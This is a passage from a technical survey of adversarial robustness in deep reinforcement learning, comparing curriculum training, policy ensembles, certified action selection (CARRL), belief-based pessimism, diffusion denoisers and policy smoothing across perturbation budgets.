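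The training runs can use either RADIAL's bounds or actual attacks. Interval bounds become very loose at large ε, which limits how large a budget RADIAL can handle. Attacks avoid this problem but might miss the worst perturbation. Wu and Vorobeychik designed theirs to lead the agent to an action with a low Q-value, not merely a different one.

The table compares RADIAL with two curricula that train on attacks. The "simple curriculum" trains once at each budget. "BCL" is the version that trains several agents at each budget and skips no budgets, and its scores come from the median of three complete repetitions. Each score under attack is the lowest of the agent's average scores against four gradient-based attacks.

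| Game | Training | No attack | 5/255 | 10/255 | 15/255 | 20/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeway | RADIAL | 33.2 | not reported | 17.1 | 13.4 | 7.9 |
| | Simple curriculum | 32.8 | not reported | 22.0 | 9.6 | 0 |
| | BCL | 34.0 | not reported | 28.8 | 21.6 | 17.4 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL | 1,350 | 582 | 0 | 0 | not reported |
| | Simple curriculum | 1,311 | 245 | 1 | 0 | not reported |
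| | BCL | 1,286 | 1,144 | 989 | 251 | not reported |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL | 44,595 | 7,195 | 495 | 0 | not reported |
| | Simple curriculum | 47,925 | 37,745 | 10 | 0 | not reported |
| | BCL | 45,815 | 31,305 | 11,405 | 6,335 | not reported |

In Pong, BCL scored a perfect 21 at a perturbation budget of 25/255, while RADIAL fell to −17.7 at 5/255. The BCL agents also kept most or all of their score when they were not attacked, so preparing for large budgets did not make them much worse at small ones.

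The simple curriculum started from an ordinary DQN agent and BCL from a RADIAL agent, which may explain part of the gap. Two other curricula allow a fairer comparison because both used RADIAL's loss and started from the same agent. One trained once at each budget, while the other could try up to three times if the unattacked score was too low. The extra attempts raised the BankHeist score at 10/255 from 60 to 1,224 and the Freeway score from 9.7 to 33.4. Discarding bad runs therefore seems to matter at least as much as raising ε gradually.

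Some of the high scores probably reflect weak attacks. The Freeway agent trained once at each budget with RADIAL's loss scored 9.7 at 10/255, 11.6 at 15/255 and 18.0 at 20/255. The standard errors were only about 0.5, too small to explain the increase, so the attacks at the larger budgets must have been too weak. The best estimate of this agent's score at 20/255 is therefore 9.7 or less.

Wu and Vorobeychik found a similar problem in Pong, where one agent's gradients were almost zero nearly everywhere. Gradient attacks can fail against such an agent even if damaging perturbations exist. Wu and Vorobeychik therefore used 1,000 random starting points in two of their four attacks, but they did not include SA-RL or PA-AD in the test.

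BCL also needs far more than one training run. Without skipping, it took 66 runs for Pong, each lasting 4.5 million frames, or about 297 million frames in total. Skipping reduced this to an average of 19 runs. Over the four games, skipping cut the number of runs by 31% to 71%, and the agents were often as good or better. In BankHeist at 15/255, the agent trained with skipping scored 587, compared with 251 without it. The best BankHeist agent, trained first with RADIAL's bounds and then with attacks, scored 962.

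PPO agents on the ProcGen games were more stable, so one run per budget was enough. RADIAL-PPO again showed specialisation on these games, as it was more robust than ordinary PPO at small budgets but less robust at large ones. Wu and Vorobeychik left out CoinRun because an agent can match RADIAL-PPO there at any ε by repeating a single action. A high score under attack in CoinRun is therefore weak evidence that a training method is robust.

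### A self-paced budget for changes to the environment

BCL decides when to move on by testing saved agents. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, 2025) instead adjusts ε continuously, according to how much robustness currently reduces the agent's performance. However, its ε is a different kind of budget, which limits the KL divergence between the simulator's next-state probabilities and those an adversary may substitute. The agent observes the true state, so a policy trained this way has no guarantee against false observations at any ε.

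The method treats ε as a context variable, a number that selects one task from a family of related tasks. The worst-case calculation for each step includes an extra variable β, whose best value measures how quickly the worst-case value of that step falls as ε grows. Adding up this cost over all future steps gives

dV/dε = −γ/(1 − γ) · E[β]

where V is the policy's worst-case return and E[β] is the average over the states and actions it encounters. After each round of training, the algorithm updates the budget:

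ε ← ε − step size × [γ/(1 − γ) · E[β] + 2w(ε − ε_target)]

The first term lowers ε when extra robustness would be expensive. The second pulls ε towards the target, with a strength set by w.

The two terms can balance before ε reaches the target. At γ = 0.99, with E[β] = 0.01 and w = 1, the budget settles about 0.5 below the target, which was 1 in the experiments. The final policy may then never train at the budget it is meant for. A larger w reduces the gap but makes the schedule less responsive to the agent's progress.

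Satheesh and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots with PPO, DDPG and SAC, and reported that it raised return under perturbation by an average of 24.1%. In one test, which added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the observations, the self-paced PPO agent scored 2,185 on HalfCheetah. PPO scored 1,397 with ε drawn at random, 1,041 with a fixed ε, and 946 with a steadily increasing ε. Ordinary PPO scored 1,280.

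On Hopper with the same noise, the self-paced agent again scored highest, at 831, but the agent trained with random ε scored 129, well below ordinary PPO's 465. Random budgets are therefore not a safe default, at least for this kind of robustness.

These tests used random disturbances, not an attacker. The agents also trained for only 1 million steps and were fairly weak. Ordinary PPO scored 1,083 on Hopper when the physics varied by up to 10%, about a third of what PPO usually scores in the unmodified simulator.

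### Training several policies and choosing among them

A single policy has to compromise between weak and strong attacks. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, avoid some of this compromise by training a small set of policies. Their agent picks one at the start of each episode and uses the returns from earlier episodes to improve its choice. The networks' weights stay fixed, so adapting to a new attacker requires no retraining.

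The agent chooses among the policies with EXP3, an algorithm for repeated decisions with uncertain payoffs. At first, it chooses each policy with equal probability. After each episode, it divides the return by the probability of the policy it chose and adds the result to that policy's total. The higher a policy's total, the more likely the agent is to choose it. Without the division, a policy could have a low total merely because the agent rarely tried it.

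The regret is the extra return the agent would have earned by using the best single policy in every episode. For K policies, T episodes and H steps per episode, with rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret compared with the best policy in the set is at most

2H √(K ln K / T)

per episode. With five policies, 1,000 steps and 800 episodes, this limit is about 201, or a fifth of the highest possible return. It takes about 12,900 episodes to bring the limit down to 50. The experiments went better than this, and the agent identified its best policy within 800 episodes.

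Low regret is useful only if the set contains a good policy for the attacker the agent meets. The agent's regret compared with all possible policies can be larger by up to a "gap", which is the most that a policy outside the set could outperform the best policy in the set against any one attacker.

Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm removes this difficulty in general. In their example, the attacker always shows the same uninformative state, and the agent has to find the one correct sequence of H actions among 2^H. They note that a small ε might rule out such cases, which require the attacker to disguise very different states as one another. They also construct a problem with two states and two actions in which any set of fewer than 2^H policies has a gap of at least ¼.

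To build the set, the method trains each new policy together with an attacker, looking for a pair in which the new policy beats every existing one by as much as possible. For example, if the existing policies earn 40 and 50 against an attacker and the new one earns 70, its advantage over the best of them is 20. The attacker only has to reveal a situation that the set handles badly, so it need not be the strongest one. In theory, training can stop once the largest possible advantage is small.

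All the policies train at one perturbation budget ε, such as 0.075 on Hopper. A small gap would therefore apply to attackers with smaller budgets but not to those with larger ones.

The next table gives the unattacked return and the lowest return under random noise, Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD. The middle column shows the results of applying the same online choice to three existing agents: ATLA, WocaR and PA-ATLA, a version of ATLA that trains against PA-AD.

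| Robot | WocaR alone | Choice of three existing agents | Choice of five new policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 3,616 / 2,390 | 3,624 / 2,442 | 3,652 / 2,526 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 / 2,722 | 4,193 / 3,158 | 6,319 / 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 / 4,269 | 6,294 / 4,328 | 7,095 / 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 / 3,164 | 5,617 / 3,246 | 5,769 / 4,312 |

Choosing online among existing agents added little, so most of the improvement on Walker2d and Ant comes from the new policies. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, the lowest returns rose by less than 100 over the middle column, with standard deviations of about 700, so those gains could easily be noise. The Walker2d result is also uncertain, because an appendix gives the median score under PA-AD as 4,239 instead of 5,803. The appendix figure and its standard deviation match those of the best WocaR agent exactly, which suggests a copying error.

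Liu and colleagues also tested the agents at several values of ε, but only with random noise. As ε grew, their method's return fell more slowly than those of PA-ATLA and WocaR, except on Hopper, where all three were nearly equal at large ε. Because the noise was random, these results give little evidence about worst-case returns beyond the training budget. In a more demanding test on Ant, the attacker switched PA-AD on and off, and the agent changed its preferred policy in response. Its average return stayed above those of the single-policy agents.

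Training the set of five policies takes fewer steps than training five separately. On every robot except Ant, the first policy takes 2.5 million steps. Each later one starts from the previous policy and takes half as many, for a total of 7.5 million. Liu and colleagues estimate that training the set takes about twice as long as training with PA-ATLA or WocaR. Three policies were enough to beat the earlier methods under PA-AD, and stopping there would reduce the total to 5 million steps.

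The greater difficulty may come after training. The agent has to try policies that may fail and observe its return after every episode, which isn't always possible outside a simulator. At 1,000 steps per episode, 800 episodes amount to 800,000 steps under attack.

### Telling the policy the budget

None of the policies trained by these methods takes ε as an input, so each has to act on ŝ without information about how far ŝ could be from the true state. The second critic in the reward-preserving method does take ε as an input, but it is used only to help choose the attacks during training.

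The three-state example shows what a policy could gain from this information. Suppose half of all episodes have no attacker and half have one who can show the agent any state. If a policy takes the right action for the observed state with probability ½ + x, raising x gains as much in the first case as it loses in the second. The average value is 50 for every x, so training on a mixture of budgets cannot raise the average. If the policy received ε as an input, it could use x = ½ when there is no attacker, for a value of 100, and x = 0 when there is one, for a value of 50. The average would then be 75.

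A designer could train such a policy by drawing a new ε for each episode and giving it to both the attacker and the agent. After training, anyone could change the ε given to the agent without altering its weights, but it would have to roughly match the attacker's actual budget. In this example, an agent told to expect an attacker when there is none earns 50 instead of 100, and an agent told to expect no attacker when there is one earns nothing.

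## Can a trained agent be given a new budget while it runs?

A policy that takes ε as an input has to learn how to act at every budget it might face. The alternative is to keep an ordinary policy unchanged and run a second calculation beside it that has ε as a setting. Changing this ε, the defence budget, changes the agent's behaviour but not its weights, so an operator could change it between decisions.

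### Choosing the best worst case

*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) introduced a defence of this kind called CARRL. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) added guarantees and more tests. CARRL starts from a DQN agent trained only on true observations. If the attack budget is no larger than the defence budget ε, the true state lies in the ball of radius ε around the observation ŝ. For each action, CARRL computes a lower bound on the Q-value that holds for every state in this ball, and the agent takes the action with the highest bound. At ε = 0, this is the ordinary DQN rule.

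Suppose the state is a single number, the agent observes ŝ = 0.5, and its two actions have the Q-values Q₁(s) = 10s and Q₂(s) = 2s + 3. An ordinary DQN agent takes action 1, which is worth 5 at the observed state, compared with 4 for action 2. If the true state could be up to ε away, the lower bounds on these values are 5 − 10ε for action 1 and 4 − 2ε for action 2, which are equal at ε = 0.125. CARRL takes the action with the higher lower bound, so raising the budget past 0.125 switches it from action 1 to action 2 without further training.

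This rule avoids low values but can still allow large mistakes. At ε = 0.2, the true state lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Action 1 is worth at least 3 and action 2 at least 3.6, so CARRL takes action 2. But in this range, action 1 is at most 0.6 worse than action 2, while action 2 can be 2.6 worse than action 1. An agent that chooses this way at every step can become very cautious.

### A lower bound for a deep network

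Finding the exact minimum of a deep network over a ball takes too long for a robot that must act in real time. CARRL instead uses a form of bound propagation that replaces the non-linear part of each neuron with straight lines. In these networks that part is a ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose that the bounds from earlier layers place a ReLU's input z between l and u. If both limits are positive, the output is z, and if both are negative, it is 0. If l is negative and u is positive, the output lies between two parallel lines:

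u/(u − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

The calculation uses the lower line where a neuron raises the Q-value and the upper line where it reduces it. With every ReLU replaced, the Q-value of each action has a linear lower bound A·s + c, where A contains one slope for each coordinate of the state. The minimum of this linear function over the ball has a closed form:

Q_low(ŝ, a) = A·ŝ + c − ‖ε ⊙ A‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1

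Here p is the norm that limits the attacker, and the q-norm is its dual. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values, and ℓ2 is its own dual. The single neuron from the first section, z = 2s₁ − s₂ + 0.5, has slopes (2, −1) and a value of 0.6 at its observed state. For an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the formula subtracts 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, which gives the same lower limit of 0.3 as before. For an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, it subtracts 0.1 × √5, or about 0.22.

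The symbol ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, so ε can be a list with a separate budget for each sensor. This suits robot states, which mix positions, angles and speeds. An operator can set the budget to 0 for a sensor that no attacker can reach.

The budget can also describe ordinary sensor noise. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, Everett and colleagues suggest ε = 2σ, which covers about 95% of errors in a single coordinate. With four independent coordinates, all four errors are within ε only about 83% of the time.

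### Results on three tasks

In cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright and earns a reward of 1 for each step, up to 200. An attack with ε = 0.075 cut the DQN agent's average reward from 200 to 105. Everett and colleagues restored it to 200 with a defence budget of 0.1. Much larger defence budgets made the reward fall steeply, whatever the size of the attack.

The second task was to steer a vehicle past another moving agent, using 11 possible headings. The attacker could change only the other agent's apparent position, so the defence used a budget of 0 for everything else. Raising the defence budget to about 0.1 reduced collisions and increased reward, but reward dropped sharply above about 0.2. In one run with a budget of 2.0 and no attacker, the vehicle drove away from the other agent and never reached its goal. Everett and colleagues think that very cautious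 actions take the vehicle into situations that did not occur in training, where the network's Q-values are unreliable.

In Pong, the attacker moved the image of the ball down by up to seven pixels. CARRL could move the ball back up by each whole number of pixels from 0 to ε and compute the Q-values for every resulting picture, so it didn't need bound propagation. Reward peaked when the defence budget was close to the attack budget. But ε was measured in pixels of movement, and the defence relied on knowing that the attacker only moved the ball down. The result is therefore weak evidence of how CARRL would perform against an attacker who can alter every pixel slightly.

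The calculation is fast for small networks. On one desktop processor, a cartpole decision took 0.68 milliseconds with CARRL and 0.24 without it, and a collision-avoidance decision took 1.85 milliseconds with CARRL and 0.30 without it.

These tests probably make the defence look stronger than it is. In cartpole and collision avoidance, the attacker took a single gradient step designed to fool an agent that trusts its observation, and did not account for CARRL's rule. An attacker who knows the rule could look for observations that make the worst-case choice a bad one, such as observations that make the agent so cautious that it never reaches its goal.

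### What CARRL's certificate covers

With each action, CARRL also returns a certificate, which is an upper bound on how far the action's true Q-value can fall below the best action's. It equals the highest upper bound over all actions minus the chosen action's lower bound. In the earlier example at ε = 0.2, the highest upper bound is 7, for action 1, and the lower bound for the chosen action, action 2, is 3.6, so the certificate is 3.4. The real shortfall is smaller, at most 2.6, because the two bounds come from different states, which cannot both be the true state.

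The guarantee applies to the network's Q-values, which are only estimates, and it assumes that training found the optimal Q-function. Everett and colleagues note that if every estimate is within α of the truth, widening the bounds by α on each side is enough, which adds 2α to the certificate, but nobody knows α for a deep network. Widening every action's bounds equally also leaves the choice of action unchanged, so the agent doesn't become more careful where its estimates are poor.

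A second limitation would remain even with a perfect Q-function. Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a and then acting optimally with true observations, so it assumes that the attack stops after one step. In the three-state example with γ = 0.99, the right action is worth 100 in every state and the wrong one 99. If the attacker can show any state, both actions have a worst case of 99, so CARRL scores them equally. Suppose it breaks the tie by staying. In S1, the certificate correctly limits the loss from that decision to 1, but the agent repeats the mistake on every later step and loses all 100. In general, to limit the total loss, the limit per decision must be divided by 1 − γ and must hold in every state the agent visits.

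The bounds also loosen as ε grows. For a single ReLU with an observed input of 0.1, the lower bound is exact at ε = 0.05 because the input stays positive. At ε = 0.2, the input can lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.3, and the linear lower bound falls to −0.075, although a ReLU never outputs less than 0. At ε = 1, the bound falls to −0.495. These errors build up across a network. In one collision-avoidance state with a large budget, Everett and colleagues computed a lower bound of 0.16 on the Q-value, while the lowest value they found by sampling was 0.3.

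Looser bounds matter only if they change which action the agent chooses. Everett and colleagues compared CARRL with a slower method with tighter bounds, and the two chose the same action more than 99% of the time for ε below 0.1. They agreed less often at larger budgets.

CARRL also needs a finite list of actions, because it computes a separate bound for each one. It can bound a policy network's action scores instead of Q-values, but the actions must still be discrete. That excludes Hopper, Walker2d and the other simulated robots used in most of this literature, because their motors take continuous commands.

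Within these limits, the operator can change the defence budget ε freely, even during an episode. Choosing its value is harder. If ε is too small, the true state may lie outside the ball, in which case the certificate no longer applies, and if ε is too large, the agent gives up reward unnecessarily. Everett and colleagues suggest adapting ε while the agent runs, but leave open how to do so without losing the guarantee.

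### Does the rule need special training?

CARRL applies worst-case reasoning only after training. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) applies it during training too, and uses the agent's history to reduce its uncertainty. The agent keeps a "belief", the set of true states consistent with everything it has observed and done. For example, if an agent on a line observes position 3 with ε = 1, it must be between 2 and 4. It moves right by 1, which puts it between 3 and 5. If it then observes 5.5, its true position must also be between 4.5 and 6.5, so only the range from 4.5 to 5 remains. The agent takes the worst case over this range instead of over every position within ε of the latest observation.

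Venkatesh and colleagues asked whether this method's robustness comes from the learned Q-function or from the rule for choosing actions. They trained a second agent, PB-GT (pessimistic behaviour, greedy target), which gathers experience under attack with the worst-case rule but learns from it with the ordinary Q-learning update. They then tested both agents' Q-functions with the worst-case rule and with the ordinary "greedy" rule, which takes the action with the highest Q-value at the observed state.

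The first test used a 5 by 5 grid in which each move subtracts 1 from the return, gold adds 10 and a bomb subtracts 10. The attacker can shift the agent's observed position by one cell. The table gives average returns over 500 training runs. The last column uses each run's lowest result across tests against 21 trained attackers and one test with no attack.

| Q-function | Action rule | No attack | Lowest of 22 |
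| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Greedy | 7 | −969 |
| Pessimistic | Greedy | −15 | −976 |
| Pessimistic | Worst case | −687 | −744 |
| PB-GT | Greedy | 7 | −950 |
| PB-GT | Worst case | −732 | −848 |

Switching from the greedy rule to the worst-case rule raised the lowest score by 232 for the pessimistic Q-function and by 102 for PB-GT. With the worst-case rule, the pessimistic update raised it by another 104. PB-GT with the greedy rule was almost as vulnerable as ordinary Q-learning, so training under attack gave little protection by itself.

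The improvement came with a large loss of performance when there was no attacker. In that setting, the ordinary agent reached the gold, while the pessimistic agent wandered until the 1,000-step limit in about 70% of episodes. Its belief rarely narrowed to a single cell, and on such a small map the remaining cells often included one beside the bomb. In 268 of the 500 runs, it scored lower with no attack than against any of the 21 attackers. Any of those attackers could have lowered its score further by reporting the true position, so none had found the worst case in those runs.

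The pessimistic agent also scored much lower when attackers could exploit knowledge of its defence. It averaged −159 against attackers that could not see its belief and −435 against attackers trained to use it. Tests like CARRL's, in which the attacker ignores the defence, may therefore greatly overstate robustness.

The clearest evidence that the rule needs no special training comes from a version of CartPole with a maximum score of 500. Venkatesh and colleagues took ordinary DQN agents and changed only the action rule. At ε = 0.05, this raised the average score from 291 to 500 under random noise, and from 300 to 500 under an attacker who tried 32 false observations per step. Agents that also had up to 50,000 steps of pessimistic fine-tuning scored slightly less, at 484 under noise and 459 under attack. The fine-tuning followed 500,000 steps of ordinary training and changed only the network's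 last layer.

The agents in this test tracked their belief with exact equations for the cart and pole. The rule did much worse without this memory. A version that took the worst case over random points in the current ball scored 287 under noise, no better than the greedy rule, and 79 against a trained attacker, compared with 213 for the greedy rule. CARRL has no memory either, but its bounds cover the whole ball, so they include any bad states that random points might miss. In a gridworld test by Sun and Zheng at ε = 0.5, the worst-case rule scored −71 without the belief and 176 with it.

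Keeping track of the belief adds computing time. On CartPole, each decision took 1.14 milliseconds, about 34 times as long as the greedy rule.

### Small tests at other budgets

Venkatesh and colleagues also tried several values of ε on ordinary CartPole agents, without retraining them. The attacker could alter only the pole's reported angle and rotation speed. The "constant error" attack applies the worst of nine fixed errors throughout the episode, and the "search" attack picks the most damaging of the nine at each step. Every score is an average over only two agents, with 20 episodes per setting.

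| ε | Greedy, constant error | Worst case, constant error | Greedy, search | Worst case, search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.025 | 330 | 500 | 141 | 500 |
| 0.05 | 51 | 500 | 488 | 500 |
| 0.10 | 11 | 140 | 500 | 191 |
| 0.15 | 17 | 9 | 371 | 87 |
| 0.20 | 33 | 9 | 15 | 30 |

The worst-case rule helped a great deal at budgets up to 0.05 and a little at 0.10, but not beyond. At a budget of 0.20, the error in the pole's angle can reach 0.20 radians (11.5 degrees), nearly the 12-degree tilt that ends an episode, so an upright pole and a falling one can look the same.

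Two agents are too few to locate the limit precisely. When Venkatesh and colleagues repeated the constant-error attack at ε = 0.05 with five agents, the worst-case rule averaged 429 instead of 500. The search attack is also unreliable, since it left the greedy agents at 500 for ε = 0.10, although a constant error of the same size reduced them to 11. Because the defence and attack budgets rose together, the test doesn't show what happens when an operator sets the wrong ε.

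Two other sweeps, on a continuous version of the grid, used two or three training runs per budget and measured only the score without an attack. In the larger one, agents using the worst-case rule averaged a negative score at all five budgets, while the ordinary agent scored 4.5. Those agents were retrained for each ε, so this sweep doesn't test changing the budget of a finished agent.

### Planning against a pessimistic model

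A different kind of add-on looks several steps ahead. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from an agent that has learned a model of its environment, which predicts the next state and reward for any action. The method leaves the agent's networks unchanged and plans afresh at every step:

1. The agent's policy suggests a sequence of actions, and the planner tries variations on it.
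2. For each variation, the model predicts the next state.
3. Projected gradient descent moves that prediction, within a small ℓ2 ball, towards a state with a lower value.
4. The model continues from the altered state, and the planner repeats the process for up to 40 steps on Hopper or 5 on Reacher.
5. The agent uses the plan that earns most under these pessimistic predictions to choose its next action.

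Altering the predictions can push the model into situations its training data barely covered. The agent therefore uses several separately trained models, and the planner stops looking ahead when their predictions differ by more than a set threshold. Without this check, the planning agent did worse than the original policy on Reacher.

Herremans and colleagues changed the mass and friction of Hopper and the damping and gear ratio of Reacher. In every test, return fell less with the pessimistic planner than with the original policy. On Hopper, planning with unaltered predictions often gave no benefit, so the improvement came from the pessimism. On Reacher, planning without pessimism already helped considerably.

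The radius in this method limits how far the next state may differ from the model's prediction. It therefore represents a change in the environment's dynamics, not a perturbation budget in the SA-MDP sense. The planner assumes the current observation is correct, so an attacker who falsifies it makes every plan start from the wrong state. These results give no evidence of robustness to false observations.

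An operator can change the radius without retraining, but only within a certain range. On Hopper, radii of 0.045, 0.06 and 0.075 all worked well, while 0.12 reduced performance. Larger radii also take the model further from its training data, so Herremans and colleagues adjusted the disagreement threshold by hand along with the radius. The method has no formal guarantee, partly because it uses a value function learned without an adversary. It is also slow, since a Hopper decision that looked 20 steps ahead took at least 0.09 seconds on a modern graphics card, which allows at most about 11 decisions per second.

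### Estimating the true state first

The third approach tries to remove the perturbation before the observation reaches the policy. Several of these methods use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise. Training adds Gaussian noise to clean data in small steps and teaches the network to predict that noise. Running the steps in reverse turns noisy data into plausible clean data. A denoiser for an agent starts this reverse process from the observation ŝ, rather than from pure noise as image generators do.

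In *DMBP*, Yang and Xu (2024) designed such a denoiser for robot states. It receives the observation, the agent's last action and its own estimates of the preceding states. It removes the noise 50 times in parallel, averages the results and passes the average to an unchanged policy. Because each estimate feeds into later ones, small errors can grow over an episode. To counter this, the network relies on its own estimates for several steps in a row during training, as it will when the agent runs.

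The denoiser needs its own training run, but that training doesn't depend on which policy it will be used with. Yang and Xu used the same denoiser for five kinds of policy, all trained offline, from a fixed set of recorded experience. The table shows results on Hopper for two of these, trained with the offline algorithms CQL and Diffusion QL. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Both attacks can change each raw coordinate by up to 0.10.

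| Condition | CQL | CQL, denoised | Diffusion QL | Diffusion QL, denoised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No noise | 97 | not reported | 96 | not reported |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.10 | 48 | 89 | 26 | 86 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.15 | 34 | 81 | 18 | 72 |
| Largest change of action | 32 | 89 | 10 | 38 |
| Lowest Q-value | 85 | 88 | 51 | 63 |

Denoising usually helped, but it lowered the score of RORL, an offline method that already includes robust training, from 80 to 59 on another Hopper dataset under the lowest-Q attack at 0.05. The attacks were also weak because they searched very little of the perturbation ball. The attacker took the defence into account, but it only drew 20 random perturbations, passed each through the denoiser and kept the most damaging one.

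DMBP has no ε, but it has a related setting, the number of denoising steps. 

*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) reports that someone has to set this number by hand for each scale and type of noise. It tried a range of settings on mazes and simulated kitchen tasks and reported the best result, and the best setting differed between datasets. A working agent can't choose its setting that way, because it doesn't see its score in advance. An operator can change the setting without retraining, but therefore needs some idea of how large the perturbations are.

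Extra denoising seems to do less harm with images than with robot states. Sun and Zheng built a denoiser for Atari screens and found that extra denoising steps slowed the agent down but didn't lower its score. This is probably because the game couldn't produce a screen with altered pixels, so the denoiser can return it to a valid one without losing information. With robot states, too much denoising could erase real differences between poses.

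Their full agent, DP-DQN, combines the denoiser with worst-case action selection over several denoised screens. They trained it once, at ε = 1/255, and tested it at larger budgets. The table gives average scores over 10 episodes under the PA-AD attack.

| Game | Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 15/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 18.7 | −20 |
| | WocaR-DQN | 21 | 21 | 19.7 | −21 |
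| | DP-DQN | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.3 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30 | 20.1 | 9.5 | 0 |
| | WocaR-DQN | 31.2 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 21.6 |
| | DP-DQN | 28.8 | 28.6 | 28.3 | 28.8 |

DP-DQN scored one or two points lower without an attack, and its score barely fell as ε grew. WocaR-DQN's score recovered at 15/255 in Freeway, but Sun and Zheng found that the agent was moving forward regardless of what it saw, which earns about 21 points, so the recovery doesn't show any useful robustness to the attack.

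Most of the protection came from the denoiser. In Pong at 15/255, an ordinary DQN agent with the denoiser in front of it scored 18.8, close to DP-DQN's 19.3, while DP-DQN's policy with worst-case selection over random points in the ball scored −21. So in Pong, a trained agent could cope with a much larger budget without any change to its weights and without being told the new ε.

These scores are not certified, because there is no proof that the denoised screen is close to the true one. The approach also depends on the attack leaving the image's content intact. Sun and colleagues found that diffusion-based defences withstand norm-bounded attacks even at large ε, but fail when an attacker replaces the screen with a realistic one that shows a different situation.

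## What can be certified about a fixed policy at each budget?

A better attacker might still lower DP-DQN's scores, whereas a certificate is a guarantee that holds against every attack within its budget. It can cover a single action or the return from a whole episode.

### Certified actions

The simplest certificate shows that no permitted observation changes the agent's action in a given state. For the SA-DQN agents at ε = 1/255, bound propagation certified every action in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. CARRL's certificate instead bounds how much value one decision can lose.

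A low certification rate can result from loose bounds rather than a fragile agent. SA-DQN agents trained with PGD instead of bound propagation also scored a perfect 21 under attack in Pong, but bound propagation certified none of their actions. Training with bound propagation keeps the bounds tight for the trained network.

If the certificate covers every action in an episode, the attacker can't change any of them, so the agent earns its unattacked return. Later episodes may visit different states, so certifying past episodes gives only statistical evidence about future ones. After 50 fully certified episodes, a designer could be 95% confident that at least 94% of all episodes would be fully certified.

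A few uncertified actions are enough to invalidate this argument. At BankHeist's rate, an episode of 1,000 decisions would contain about 16 that an attacker might change. If each had two possible actions, the episode could follow 65,536 paths, and these lead to new states that need their own certificates.

Many of those changes in action would do no harm. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a Pong agent's actions matter much more when the ball is approaching its paddle than when it is moving away. Their method certifies the total reward directly and allows individual actions to change.

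### Policy smoothing

The method is a form of randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to a policy's observations to make its behaviour under attack certifiable. At every step, the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate of its observation, then acts as usual. The attacker has an ℓ2 budget b for the whole episode. If Δₜ is the perturbation at step t, the attacker must satisfy

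√(‖Δ₁‖² + ‖Δ₂‖² + …) ≤ b

It can spend the whole budget on one step or spread it over many.

Suppose that the return reaches some threshold with probability p when nobody attacks. Under any attack within the budget, it still reaches the threshold with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − b/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of this function. If the attacker has to choose all its perturbations in advance, the formula follows in four steps:

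1. Join the noise from every step into one long vector. Some noise vectors lead to a return above the threshold, and these have a total probability of p.
2. The attack moves the centre of the noise by a distance of at most b.
3. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, identifies the set of probability p that loses the most from this move. It is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the move.
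4. Measured along the direction of the move, this set contains all noise below σΦ⁻¹(p). After a move of b, the noise lands there with probability Φ((σΦ⁻¹(p) − b)/σ), which is the formula above.

The table gives the guaranteed probability for σ = 0.2.

| Probability without an attack | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.4 | b = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.003 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
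| 0.9997 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.28 |

Because the budget b appears only in the final calculation, a designer can run the noisy policy once, record the returns, and compute the guarantee for any b from them.

### Why an adaptive attacker needs a new proof

Step 2 of the argument above fails if the attacker reacts to what happens during the episode. The agent's first action reveals something about the noise it drew, which the attacker can use to choose the second perturbation. For example, it might push the second observation up when the first noise value was positive and down when it was negative. The noise and perturbations together then no longer form a Gaussian with a shifted centre.

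Kumar and colleagues prove that the formula still holds. They first show that for any randomized attacker, some deterministic attacker does at least as much damage. They then work backwards from the end of the episode, showing that once the earlier steps have happened, the worst possible loss depends on the remaining budget but not on the direction of the perturbation, because Gaussian noise is the same in every direction. They can therefore move the budget from each step to the one before it without changing the worst case. Repeating this puts the entire budget into one coordinate of the first observation, where the attacker has nothing to react to.

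### From probabilities to a mean return

To bound the mean return, the designer applies the formula at every threshold and adds up the results. Suppose a noisy agent earns 200 in 90% of episodes, 100 in 9% and nothing in 1%, for a mean of 189. Under attack at σ = 0.2 and b = 0.2, it still earns at least 100 with probability at least 0.91, and 200 with probability at least 0.61. Its mean return is therefore at least 100 × 0.91 + 100 × 0.61 = 152.

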